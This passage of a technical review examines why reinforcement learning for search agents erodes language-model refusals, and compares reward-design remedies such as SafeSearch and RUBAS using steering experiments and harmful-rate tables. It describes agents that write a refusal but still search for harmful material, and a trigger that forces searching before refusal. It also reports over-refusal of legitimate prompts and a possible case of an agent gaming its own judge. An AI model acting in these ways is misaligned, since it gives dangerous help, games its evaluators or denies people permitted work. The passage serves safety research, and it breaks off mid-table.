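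Rollouts like this earn a high reward in training, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar queries as well as similar answers. The habit of following the request's wording in queries is dangerous when the request is harmful, because the model then searches for the harmful information. Instruction tuning had taught it to search for something else, such as the legal consequences.

To support this account, Yang and colleagues tracked two GRPO runs over 200 steps. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose while search safety fell, measured with the trigger that makes the agent search before it can refuse. They also measured how similar in meaning the search queries were to the harmful requests, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The trigger raised this similarity from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Llama.

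Those similarity scores compare the trained agents with and without the trigger, so they don't show that training caused the copying. The training curves are more relevant, but two things can change together during training without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues also found that GRPO did more damage in their tests, which they attribute to GRPO giving the query the same credit as the rest of the rollout. But Zhan and colleagues found PPO more damaging.

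Training may also reinforce persistence. When a harmful search returns nothing useful, the trained Qwen agent often searches again with a more specific query. This strategy works well for trivia questions, which nearly always have an answer, and it resembles what Search-R1 does when the tool finds nothing.

### A direction for harmful searching

Yang and colleagues looked for a matching change inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a behaviour. The usual method is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of examples and subtract one average from the other:

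$$d=\frac{\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}}{\lVert\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}\rVert}$$

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. Yang and colleagues take the activations at the marker that opens the first search query, just before the model writes the query. They use only the instruction-tuned starting models and compute two directions:

- The **request direction** is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, with the search trigger on in both cases.
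- The **trigger direction** uses only harmful requests. It is the average with the trigger on, when the model tends to write a harmful query, minus the average with the trigger off, when the model refuses and then searches for something harmless.

They could not compute a trigger direction for Llama, because without the trigger it usually refuses outright and rarely searches.

To test whether the direction influences harmful queries or only accompanies them, Yang and colleagues steered the starting models by adding a multiple of the direction to their activations (h′ = h + αd) as they wrote. They gave the models 271 harmful requests not used to compute the directions, kept the trigger on, and scored the resulting queries.

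| Model | Direction added | α | Search safety (0–100) | Safe queries out of 267 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | – | 36.1 | 78 |
| | trigger direction, layer 14 | +2 | 64.5 | 158 |
| | trigger direction, layer 14 | −1 | 29.8 | 67 |
| | refusal direction, layer 26 | +2 | 66.5 | 178 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | – | 27.6 | 57 |
| | request direction, layer 20 | +2 | 54.5 | 132 |
| | request direction, layer 20 | −2 | 18.8 | 38 |

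Steering along these directions roughly doubles the number of safe queries in both models, so the directions influence what the model searches for. The steered Qwen model often puts a phrase such as "legal consequences of" (about 22% of queries) or "ethical implications of" (about 17%) before the request.

Yang and colleagues then measured how far the activations move along these directions during search training. By step 200 of GRPO, with the trigger on, the trained agents' activations were about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as those of the starting models. Because the directions come from the starting models, Yang and colleagues conclude that training pushes queries along an existing representation of harmful searching rather than creating a new one.

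This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has two problems. First, Yang and colleagues define both directions as the harmful average minus the harmless one, so adding them should make queries more harmful, but in their results it makes queries safer. They may have flipped the sign somewhere without saying so. Alternatively, at least the request direction may partly represent the model's recognition that a request is harmful, so strengthening it could make the model more careful. In that case, a larger value in the trained agents would be hard to interpret as a shift towards harmful searching.

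The other problem is that the 2.5-fold shift comes from different layers than the best steering results. In Qwen, steering worked best at layer 14, but the shift was measured at layer 28. In Llama, the layers were 20 and 24, respectively. Each layer has its own direction, so Yang and colleagues measured the shift along a different vector from the one that changed the queries. They also tried training with a penalty on the direction, which tests more directly whether the direction matters.

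### How it differs from the refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction, the refusal direction, from a chat model's activations largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In Qwen, the harmful-search direction is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, so moving the activations along one has almost no effect on their position along the other. If search training simply weakened refusal, the two directions should be much the same.

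The way Yang and colleagues compute the trigger direction probably explains much of this. Both of its averages use the same harmful requests, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels out whatever the model represents about the request's harmfulness. They also take the activations just before the model writes a query, after any opening refusal, so the difference should mostly concern which query comes next. The request direction compares harmful requests with harmless ones, which is much closer to how researchers find the refusal direction. It overlaps with the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 at layer 26 in Qwen (0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical).

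Near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. It shows that the trigger direction differs from the refusal direction, but not what the trigger direction represents. The steering results are more informative. Adding the refusal direction gives the highest safety score in the table, but it does so by making the model write refusals in place of search queries. When steered with the trigger direction, the model still writes search queries, but their content changes.

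In another experiment, Yang and colleagues started the trained Qwen agent's response with a sentence of refusal, followed immediately by the marker that opens a search. Despite the refusal, the agent searched for harmful material and used what it found. Its search safety was 46.0, compared with 72.3 when it responded freely, and its answer safety fell from 89.5 to 70.9.

Studies of other models also suggest that a model can detect harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction produces refusals without changing whether the model treats the instruction as harmful.

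Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Showing Llama-3.1-8B the tools while telling it to reply in ordinary prose lowered its refusal rate from 94.1% to 39.5%. The activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well in all eight models, but with tools present, a request had to register as more harmful before the models refused it.

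*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of five models, found that activation along the refusal direction fell in four of them when tools were available. Restoring it to its normal level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all. Weaker refusal activation therefore seems to be only part of the cause.

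Neither study trained its models to search, so their results help explain why giving a model a search tool weakens refusal before any training, but not why training weakens it further. Both find that the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap strongly, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 in Gupta and colleagues' models. This doesn't contradict the near-orthogonality in Qwen, because both studies compute their harmfulness directions by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, which is also how the request direction is computed.

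### A theory of when safety survives

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that rewarding correct answers need not harm safety. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is correct, for example by exact match.

They treat a model as first choosing a path r, which is a general way of responding to the prompt x, and then writing the words. Each path has a probability of success g(r) and a probability of being safe s(r). If training fully optimises the reward minus a KL penalty of weight β, the new probability of each path is

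$$p^{*}(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)\,w(r)}{\sum_{r'}p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r'\mid x)\,w(r')},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

where p_ref is the probability before training. Paths that succeed more often gain probability, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. The change in average safety is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

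Cho and colleagues state this result as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal. If more successful paths tend to be less safe, the covariance is negative and safety falls. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

For example, take two paths that are equally likely before training, with β = 0.5:

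| Path | Success g | Safety s | Weight w | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | e^1.6 ≈ 4.95 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | e^0.8 ≈ 2.23 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Average success rises from 0.60 to 0.68, while average safety falls from 0.60 to about 0.45 (0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 1.0). The covariance formula gives the same change in safety, −0.546/3.589 ≈ −0.15. If the two success rates were swapped, so that the safe path succeeded more often, average safety would rise to 0.75.

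A β of 0.5 is far larger than the values developers use. Cho and colleagues, for example, trained with 0.0001 and 0.001. With β = 0.001, the optimal model in this example would almost always take path A, and safety would drop to 0.2. Real training stops long before reaching that optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change in safety better than its size.

Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit on how far safety can fall, which doesn't require knowing how success and safety are related. The limit is the square root of the χ² divergence, which measures how much the path probabilities have changed. In the example, the limit is 0.38 and safety actually falls by 0.15. With β = 0.001, the limit rises to 1, which is uninformative because safety only ranges from 0 to 1.

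The larger problem for search agents is that the theorem applies to each training prompt separately. Almost every path on a trivia question is safe, so the covariance is close to zero and the formula correctly predicts almost no loss of safety on that question. The formula makes no prediction for a harmful prompt that never appears in training, because neither the reward nor the KL penalty acts on it.

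Cho and colleagues suggest that safety and success will be independent if the reward is zero outside the target task. Every path on a harmful prompt would then have the same weight, so training would not change how the agent responds to it. But this argument holds only if the training objective includes harmful prompts, which search training normally leaves out. The same network weights produce the agent's responses to trivia and to harmful requests, so an update that encourages searching on one can also change the other. The theorem leaves out this transfer, which an explanation of the lost refusals has to cover.

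### Mathematics and code as counter-evidence

Experiments can detect this kind of transfer, although it can't be inferred from the theorem. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, using 1,418 prompts from five safety collections. After reinforcement learning, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions, the share rose by 24.8 points.

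The average obscures some increases in harmfulness, however. It includes models without ordinary instruction tuning, which refused less to begin with, and some of these became much less harmful. The two instruction-tuned models that Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics got worse on BeaverTails, by far the largest of the collections. Their harmful rates rose from 14.3% to 17.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 9.9% to 15.7% for the 32-billion-parameter one, with standard errors of about one point on each figure. Results on the four smaller collections were mixed. A model trained on code hardly changed on BeaverTails, going from 14.3% to 14.9%.

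These two mathematics models also learned very little. The larger one went from 81.6% to 82.2% on a standard mathematics test, and the smaller one fell from 77.2% to 76.2%. The models trained by imitation scored above 91% on the same test. Search training raised the HotpotQA score of Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent from 28.1% to 38.3%. Training that barely changes what a model can do may also barely change its safety, so the comparison with imitation may understate how much reinforcement learning weakens safety.

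Even so, the safety losses from mathematics training are much smaller than some of those from search training, such as the loss behind the 33-point rise in Shen and colleagues' Llama agent. Zhan and colleagues' GRPO agent became safer during search training, so a reward for correct answers does not always weaken refusal. The larger losses probably depend on other features of search training, such as the required search, the retrieved text and how far training moves the model from its starting point.

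### Agent training without a reward

Refusal can also weaken in training that uses no reward. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with supervised learning, using only harmless examples, to navigate websites or write code. Llama-3.1-8B completed 23.8% of their harmful web tasks before this training and 61.9% after it, while its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%.

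Some of the increase in completed harmful tasks reflects greater skill, because the original Llama model completed only 2.4% of harmless web tasks and the trained one completed 22.4%. Refusal rates better separate willingness from skill, but they changed less consistently. In the web tests, they rose slightly for GLM-4-9B and from 3.2% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the coding tests, they fell for all five models, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash dropping from 19.9% to 3.2%.

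Hahm and colleagues trace the change in Llama to the first few words of its responses. Before training, every refusal on the web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, the model was much more likely to open by starting the task. Putting "I can't" at the start of the trained model's responses made it refuse every harmful web task, so training had not erased its ability to refuse.

Search training could have a similar effect, because the required format makes the agent begin with reasoning and a search instead of a refusal. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that making an agent search first does so much damage to its safety. Adding "I can't" is a crude fix, since it also cut Llama's success on harmless web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%.

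## Adding a reward for safe and helpful final answers

Search training normally includes no harmful requests, so a direct remedy is to add some and reward safe answers to them. Zhan and colleagues do this with SafeSearch, their training method for search agents. Most of its safety reward depends on the final answer, and a smaller part on whether the search queries are safe.

### How SafeSearch scores an answer

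SafeSearch trains on a shuffled mixture of trivia questions and harmful requests, and scores the two differently. For trivia, the reward is exact match minus 0.1 for bad formatting, as in utility-only training. For a harmful request, the GPT-OSS-20B judge gives the same safety label and helpfulness rating (H) as in the safety tests. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}-1.5 & \text{if the answer is unsafe}\\ H & \text{if the answer is safe}\end{cases}$$

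A badly formatted answer loses any positive score and another 0.1. When training with PPO, Zhan and colleagues multiply the result by 0.5, which gives these rewards:

| Final answer to a harmful request | Score | Reward with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, badly formatted | −1.6 | −0.80 |
| Unsafe | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Safe, badly formatted | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.50 |
| Safety education only | 2 | 1.00 |
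| Partial answer or useful alternative | 3 | 1.50 |
| Full answer that the judge considers safe | 4 | 2.00 |

A correct trivia answer earns 1.0, which is less than the reward for offering a useful alternative to a harmful request. Refusing a trivia question still earns nothing, so the agent gains from refusing only when the request is harmful. The refusal must also follow the required format, with the final answer inside a marked box. A plain "I can't help with that" outside the box would presumably count as badly formatted and earn −0.05.

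With GRPO, Zhan and colleagues multiply the safety score by 0.1 instead of 0.5. This should make almost no difference because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. With PPO, the factor affects how strongly the harmful requests influence training.

### The origin in safe-completion training

The idea of rewarding helpfulness within safety limits comes from OpenAI, which used it to train GPT-5 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). Earlier models such as o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 worked out all the electrical specifications for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request was phrased as an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information began with "Tell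 me how to light". GPT-5 withheld the numbers even for the engineering wording, and offered safety standards and a checklist of questions for suppliers instead.

Safe-completion training has two stages. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of response, which are a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

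$$r=h\cdot s$$

where s measures how well the response follows the safety policy and h how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A response can score well on h by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful instead.

SafeSearch has no imitation stage and combines safety and helpfulness differently. In OpenAI's formula, a severe violation earns 0, the same as a safe but completely unhelpful answer. SafeSearch scores an unsafe answer 2.5 points below a bare refusal, before scaling. OpenAI's safety score also has intermediate values for borderline violations. SafeSearch penalises slight and severe violations equally, so it gives an agent no incentive to make an unsafe answer less dangerous.

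Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise identical versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on the 1–4 scale that SafeSearch later adopted. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

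Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues report that the unsafe answers tended to be less severe. This is consistent with a reward that penalises serious violations more than borderline ones, so SafeSearch may not have the same benefit.

### How far the harmful rate falls

SafeSearch greatly reduces the harmful rate in Zhan and colleagues' tests, but the 3-billion-parameter agent remains unsafe on disguised requests. The table shows harmful rates after PPO training, with the reduction relative to utility-only training in brackets. It includes two sets of results for the 7-billion-parameter agent because the figures changed between versions of the study.

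| Agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, utility-only | 51.4% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| 3B, SafeSearch | 14.3% (−72%) | 15.0% (−76%) | 48.9% (−45%) |
| 7B, utility-only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| 7B, SafeSearch, earlier version | 6.7% (−79%) | 3.3% (−91%) | 15.6% (−82%) |
| 7B, SafeSearch, latest version | 2.2% (−93%) | 0.2% (−99%) | 1.9% (−98%) |

The study's abstracts disagree because its two versions report different results. The March 2026 conference abstract gives a reduction of "over 70%", which fits the earlier 7-billion-parameter results. The later preprint's abstract gives "over 90%" for a 7-billion-parameter model, which fits the newer ones. The utility-only rates are the same in both versions, so the change comes from the SafeSearch agent, which Zhan and colleagues seem to have retrained. Neither figure holds for the 3-billion-parameter agent on WildTeaming,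 where its harmful rate fell by less than half.

Both SafeSearch agents are also safer on all three sets than the plain models they started from, so the reward does more than restore the refusals lost in search training. The WildTeaming results are the least surprising, because the harmful training requests come from the same collection. RRB and StrongREJECT better test whether the safer behaviour carries over to other requests.

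The change of version also complicates the check with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Claude's harmful rates for the SafeSearch agent are 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7% on the three sets, close to the rates GPT-OSS-20B gave the earlier agent. Zhan and colleagues may have run this check on the earlier agent and not repeated it. In that case, the apparent rise on WildTeaming from 1.9% to 15.7% would come from comparing two different agents, and would no longer suggest that the agent had learned to score well with its own judge in particular. Zhan and colleagues would also not have checked the very low rates in the latest version with a second judge.

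Shen and colleagues trained their own SafeSearch agents and found smaller improvements, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Model | Prompts | Plain model | Untrained agent | Utility-only | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RRB | 24.7% | 37.3% | 44.4% | 18.7% |
| | StrongREJECT | 25.9% | 32.3% | 41.9% | 17.9% |
| | WildTeaming | 87.2% | 86.8% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RRB | 10.2% | 16.4% | 49.1% | 18.6% |
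| | StrongREJECT | 4.8% | 10.2% | 22.5% | 19.8% |
| | WildTeaming | 42.2% | 55.2% | 60.2% | 35.9% |

For Qwen, the harmful rate falls by between 57% and 73%, and the SafeSearch agent is again safer than the plain model. Llama's results are worse. On StrongREJECT, SafeSearch lowers its rate only from 22.5% to 19.8%, which is still four times the plain model's rate and nearly twice the untrained agent's. A developer who started from this Llama model and cared mainly about plainly worded harmful requests would get a safer agent by skipping search training.

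Shen and colleagues use SafeSearch as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Their judge and training setup also give higher harmful rates for the utility-only Qwen agent than Zhan and colleagues report (44.4% against 32.4% on RRB), but this gap is too small to explain the difference between 18.7% and 2.2%. The safety reward clearly helps in both groups' experiments, but the near-zero harmful rates come from one group's training of one model.

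### Training without the helpfulness score

Zhan and colleagues also trained agents with a simpler reward that gives every safe answer a flat 4, however helpful it is. The cleanest comparison is between two 7-billion-parameter agents from the earlier version of the study, both trained without the query reward:

| Reward for a safe answer | Measure | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
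| Helpfulness score, 1 to 4 | Harmful rate | 10.2% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| | Helpfulness of safe answers | 2.59 | 2.36 | 2.49 |
| Flat 4 | Harmful rate | 4.8% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| | Helpfulness of safe answers | 2.04 | 1.83 | 1.81 |

The flat reward makes the agent safer but less helpful. Suppose the agent can either refuse outright, which is always safe, or attempt a more useful answer that the judge labels unsafe with probability p. Refusing earns 4, while the attempt earns 4(1 − p) − 1.5p = 4 − 5.5p on average. The attempt earns less whenever p is above zero, so training pushes the agent towards refusing outright.

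With the helpfulness score, refusing earns only 1, and the attempt earns more on average when

$$(1-p)H-1.5p>1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\frac{H-1}{H+1.5}$$

Attempting a useful alternative (H = 3) earns more on average than refusing if the chance of an unsafe answer is below 44%. For a full answer (H = 4), the limit is 55%. These limits are high for a safety reward. Useful answers that are always safe would earn even more, but an agent that cannot reliably write them still does better, within these limits, by risking an unsafe answer than by refusing. This could explain why the harmful rate on WildTeaming is four times as high with the helpfulness score as without it. A larger penalty than −1.5 would lower the limits, but Zhan and colleagues did not test other values.

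Adding the helpfulness score reduces safety less when training also includes the query reward. The agent trained with both has a harmful rate of 15.6% on WildTeaming, compared with 10.1% without the helpfulness score, but it is safer on StrongREJECT.

In the latest version, the agent trained without the helpfulness score refuses even more bluntly. Its safe answers average 1.81 for helpfulness on RRB, 1.70 on StrongREJECT and 1.45 on WildTeaming. A bare refusal or an irrelevant reply scores 1, the lowest possible score, and the next score is 2, so an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of the safe WildTeaming answers scored 1.

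Without the helpfulness score, the agent also refuses more legitimate requests. On 300 OR-Bench prompts, which sound harmful but are not, the agent trained without the score refused 27.3%, compared with 12.1% for the full SafeSearch agent. Its safe answers were also less helpful, scoring 2.96 against the full agent's 3.49. Adding the helpfulness score more than halved the refusal rate, but the untrained agent refused only 5.4%.

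### Coarse and detailed rewards in tool-using agents

SafeSearch's final-answer reward cannot tell the agent which step made an answer unsafe. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, tested whether a more detailed reward works better for agents that use many kinds of tools, such as those that manage files or send messages. Their method, also called RUBAS, scores the whole rollout on four dimensions:

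- **Tool-use safety** depends on which tools the agent calls, in what order and how often.
- **Argument safety** depends on what the agent passes to those tools, such as a password or a payment amount.
- **Response safety** depends on the final message to the user.
- **Helpfulness** depends on whether the agent completes a legitimate task.

For each training task, GPT-5.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a particular tool. A program checks all of them except whether the agent refused, which a separate model decides. The criteria in each dimension give a score r_i from −1 (none met) to 1 (all met), and the main part of the reward is a weighted average:

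$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights depend on the type of task. "Sensitive" tasks are legitimate but easy to get wrong in a harmful way.

| Task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

RUBAS gives helpfulness no weight on harmful tasks, so unlike SafeSearch, it does not encourage useful alternatives to a harmful request. It tests the value of a detailed reward but not of safe completions.

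Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with two coarser rewards, using GRPO to train agents with each. The rule-based reward gives 1 on a harmful task if the agent refuses and calls no tools, and 0 otherwise. On a harmless task, it gives 1 for calling any tool, even a useless one. The guard-model reward uses Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the user's request and the agent's final response, and gives 1 for safe and −1 for unsafe.

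The three rewards treat an agent that calls a forbidden tool and then refuses very differently. The values below assume that the agent finishes its response and that the RUBAS criteria cover only tool use and the response:

| Behaviour on a harmful task | Rule-based | Guard model | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses without calling a tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls a forbidden tool, then refuses | 0 | 1 | −0.09 |
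| Calls a forbidden tool and gives a harmful response | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The behaviour in the middle row resembles that of the search agents that write a refusal but still search for harmful material. The guard model does not receive the tool call, so it gives this behaviour the same reward as a clean refusal. The rule-based reward scores it no higher than complete compliance, and only RUBAS scores it between complete compliance and a clean refusal.

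The detailed reward gave the best results on both Qwen models, though its lead varied. The table's average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and the tool-use score measures whether the agent can still call functions correctly.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Rule-based | Guard model | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Average risk | 52.7% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
| | Tool-use score | 83.7% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
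| Qwen3-14B | Average risk | 54.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| | Tool-use score | 85.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Average risk | 37.1% | 24.6% | 20.7% | 28.2% |
| | Tool-use score | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% |

On Qwen3-8B, the rule-based reward reduces risk about three-quarters as much as RUBAS does. On Qwen3-14B, RUBAS is only 1.6 points ahead. The benchmark closest to the search-agent tests is AgentHarm, which consists of openly malicious requests. On AgentHarm, the rule-based reward and RUBAS both lower Qwen3-8B's harm score from 52.9% to 0, and the guard model lowers it to 2.2%, so a coarse reward may be enough for refusing plainly harmful requests. Most of RUBAS's advantage on Qwen3-8B comes from other risks, such as instructions that an attacker adds to the prompt.

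The results for GLM-4.7-Flash are a stronger reason to use a detailed reward. With either coarse reward, the model collapsed into repetitive text or stopped calling tools, and the same happened with two more random seeds. Its average risk with these rewards looks lower than with RUBAS only because a broken agent does little harm. Loye and colleagues suggest that this model is more sensitive to reward design. The training data may have contributed too, since 85% of the tasks are harmful, and on those the rule-based reward favours an agent that never calls a tool.

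Greater detail may not be the only reason RUBAS avoided the collapse. RUBAS also subtracts 0.6 when the agent leaves out its final reasoning, and neither coarse reward has this penalty.

Loye and colleagues also removed the dimensions one at a time. Removing response safety lowered the average safety score by 12.0 points, the largest drop, which supports SafeSearch's emphasis on the final answer. Removing tool-use safety lowered it by 5.7 points. Removing argument safety lowered the tool-use score by 3.8 points but raised the safety score by 6.2, so adding dimensions does not always make an agent safer.

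Loye and colleagues did not test RUBAS on search-trained agents, and the reward would need changes to suit such agents. The agents in their study choose among many tools, some of which are inherently dangerous, so it makes sense to give the choice of tool the largest weight on harmful tasks. A search agent usually has one tool, and the danger lies in its queries. In RUBAS, a search query counts as an argument, which has a weight of only 0.5 on harmful tasks.

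## Adding a reward for safe search queries

A reward based only on the final answer gives two refusals the same score, even if the agent searched for harmful material before one of them. SafeSearch therefore adds a second, much smaller reward for the queries. Zhan and colleagues report that this query-level reward makes their agent both safer and more helpful. The reward seems to work largely by making the agent search less, and its effect is hard to separate from differences between training runs.

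### How the reward works

When SafeSearch trains on a harmful request, the GPT-OSS-20B judge labels every query the agent writes. Under its instructions, a query is unsafe if it seeks step-by-step help with wrongdoing or ways to evade detection, while queries about news, history or factual background are usually safe. When in doubt, the judge should choose unsafe. It reads only the query, not the user's request, so its labels can't account for why the agent is searching. Yang and colleagues penalize internal activations instead, which requires no query judge.

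A safe query earns +1 and an unsafe one −3.5. Each query counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, and the agent can make at most three. With PPO, the total reward for a harmful request is

$$R=0.5\left[s+0.01\sum_{k=1}^{n}0.9^{\,k-1}v_k\right]$$

where s is the score for the final answer, n is the number of queries and v_k is +1 or −3.5. For well-formatted answers, this gives:

| Final answer | Queries | Calculation | Total reward |
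|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, helpfulness 3 | none | 0.5 × 3 | 1.50 |
| Safe, helpfulness 3 | two safe | 0.5 × (3 + 0.01 × 1.9) | 1.51 |
| Safe, helpfulness 3 | one unsafe | 0.5 × (3 − 0.01 × 3.5) | 1.48 |
| Bare refusal | none | 0.5 × 1 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | one unsafe | 0.5 × (1 − 0.01 × 3.5) | 0.48 |
| Unsafe | one unsafe | 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.01 × 3.5) | −0.77 |

With the query reward, a refusal without a harmful search scores only about 0.02 higher than a refusal that follows one. Even three unsafe queries lower the reward by only 0.047, less than a tenth of the 0.5 gap between adjacent helpfulness scores.

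The reward also affects whether searching is worthwhile at all. If a query has probability p of being safe, it earns p − 3.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 3.5 on average, which is positive only when p is above about 78%. An agent whose queries are safe less often than that scores higher on this term by not searching.

### Whether a query keeps its own credit

SafeSearch gives each query's reward at the query's last token instead of at the end of the rollout. An earlier method, StepSearch, also puts a reward at the end of each search round, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025). Depending on the algorithm, this placement could help explain how such a small term has an effect.

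PPO calculates a separate advantage for each token t:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here r_t is the reward given at that token, and V_t is the second model's estimate of the reward still to come. The difference δ_t is positive when the outcome at that token is better than the second model predicted. The settings γ and λ, both between 0 and 1, control how much weight later differences get.

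If both settings are 1, a query's tokens get credit for everything that follows, including the final answer. Switching from an unsafe query to a safe one then adds 0.0225, while switching from an unsafe answer to a safe one with helpfulness 3 adds 2.25, a hundred times as much. If λ is 0.95 instead, a surprise 200 tokens later is multiplied by 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, while the reward at the end of the query counts almost in full. The query reward could then noticeably influence how the agent writes queries. The final answer would still matter through the second model's estimates, which change as soon as a query makes a good or bad answer more likely.

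GRPO normally doesn't preserve this placement of the reward, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In verl, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, the GRPO code first adds up all the rewards in a rollout. Zhan and colleagues may have used different code for their GRPO agents. They say they normalise rewards within each group, but they don't say whether a query's reward stays with its own tokens.

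Even without the placement, the query reward can break ties in GRPO. Suppose five rollouts for a harmful request each make one search and end in a safe answer with helpfulness 3. Before the overall scaling, the four rollouts with safe queries score 3.01 and the one with an unsafe query scores 2.965. The mean is 3.001 and the standard deviation is 0.018, so the four get an advantage of +0.5 and the other gets −2.0. GRPO magnifies the difference of 0.045 just as it can magnify a small bonus for searching.

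Without the query reward, the five scores would tie, and only the KL penalty would affect the update, as *ProCAP* (2026) points out. Ties should be common, because a well-formatted answer to a harmful request has only five possible scores.

The query reward has almost no influence when the answers differ. If the rollout with the unsafe query had given an answer with helpfulness 4, its score would be 3.965 and its advantage +2.0. The update would then make the unsafe query more likely, despite the penalty.

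Experiments with trivia questions suggest that where a reward is applied can matter. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to search once and then answer, with extra rewards for a working search and for finding the reference answer. The agent reached 0.335 exact match with ordinary GRPO, which merges these rewards into one score, and 0.501 with a version that calculates a separate advantage for each turn.

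The extra rewards in that experiment were worth up to 0.7, compared with 1 for a correct answer, so they were far larger than SafeSearch's query reward. The method would also be hard to use for safety. It needs every rollout in a group to have the same number of turns, so it can't compare refusing at once with searching first. The number of rollouts also grows exponentially with the number of turns, reaching 125 per request with groups of five and three searches before the answer.

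Wei and colleagues found a smaller benefit for PPO. Rewards from a judge at the end of each turn gave an average exact match of 0.447 over seven question sets, compared with 0.432 for a reward on the final answer alone. The results in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* are less favourable to step-by-step rewards. Among the four methods it compared under GRPO, the plain outcome reward had the highest average accuracy in three of five setups.

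### The effect on harmful rates

Zhan and colleagues tested the query reward by training a 7-billion-parameter agent without it and keeping the rest of SafeSearch. The table covers both versions of their study:

| Version | Agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | without query reward | 10.2% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| | full SafeSearch | 6.7% | 3.3% | 15.6% |
| Latest | without query reward | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
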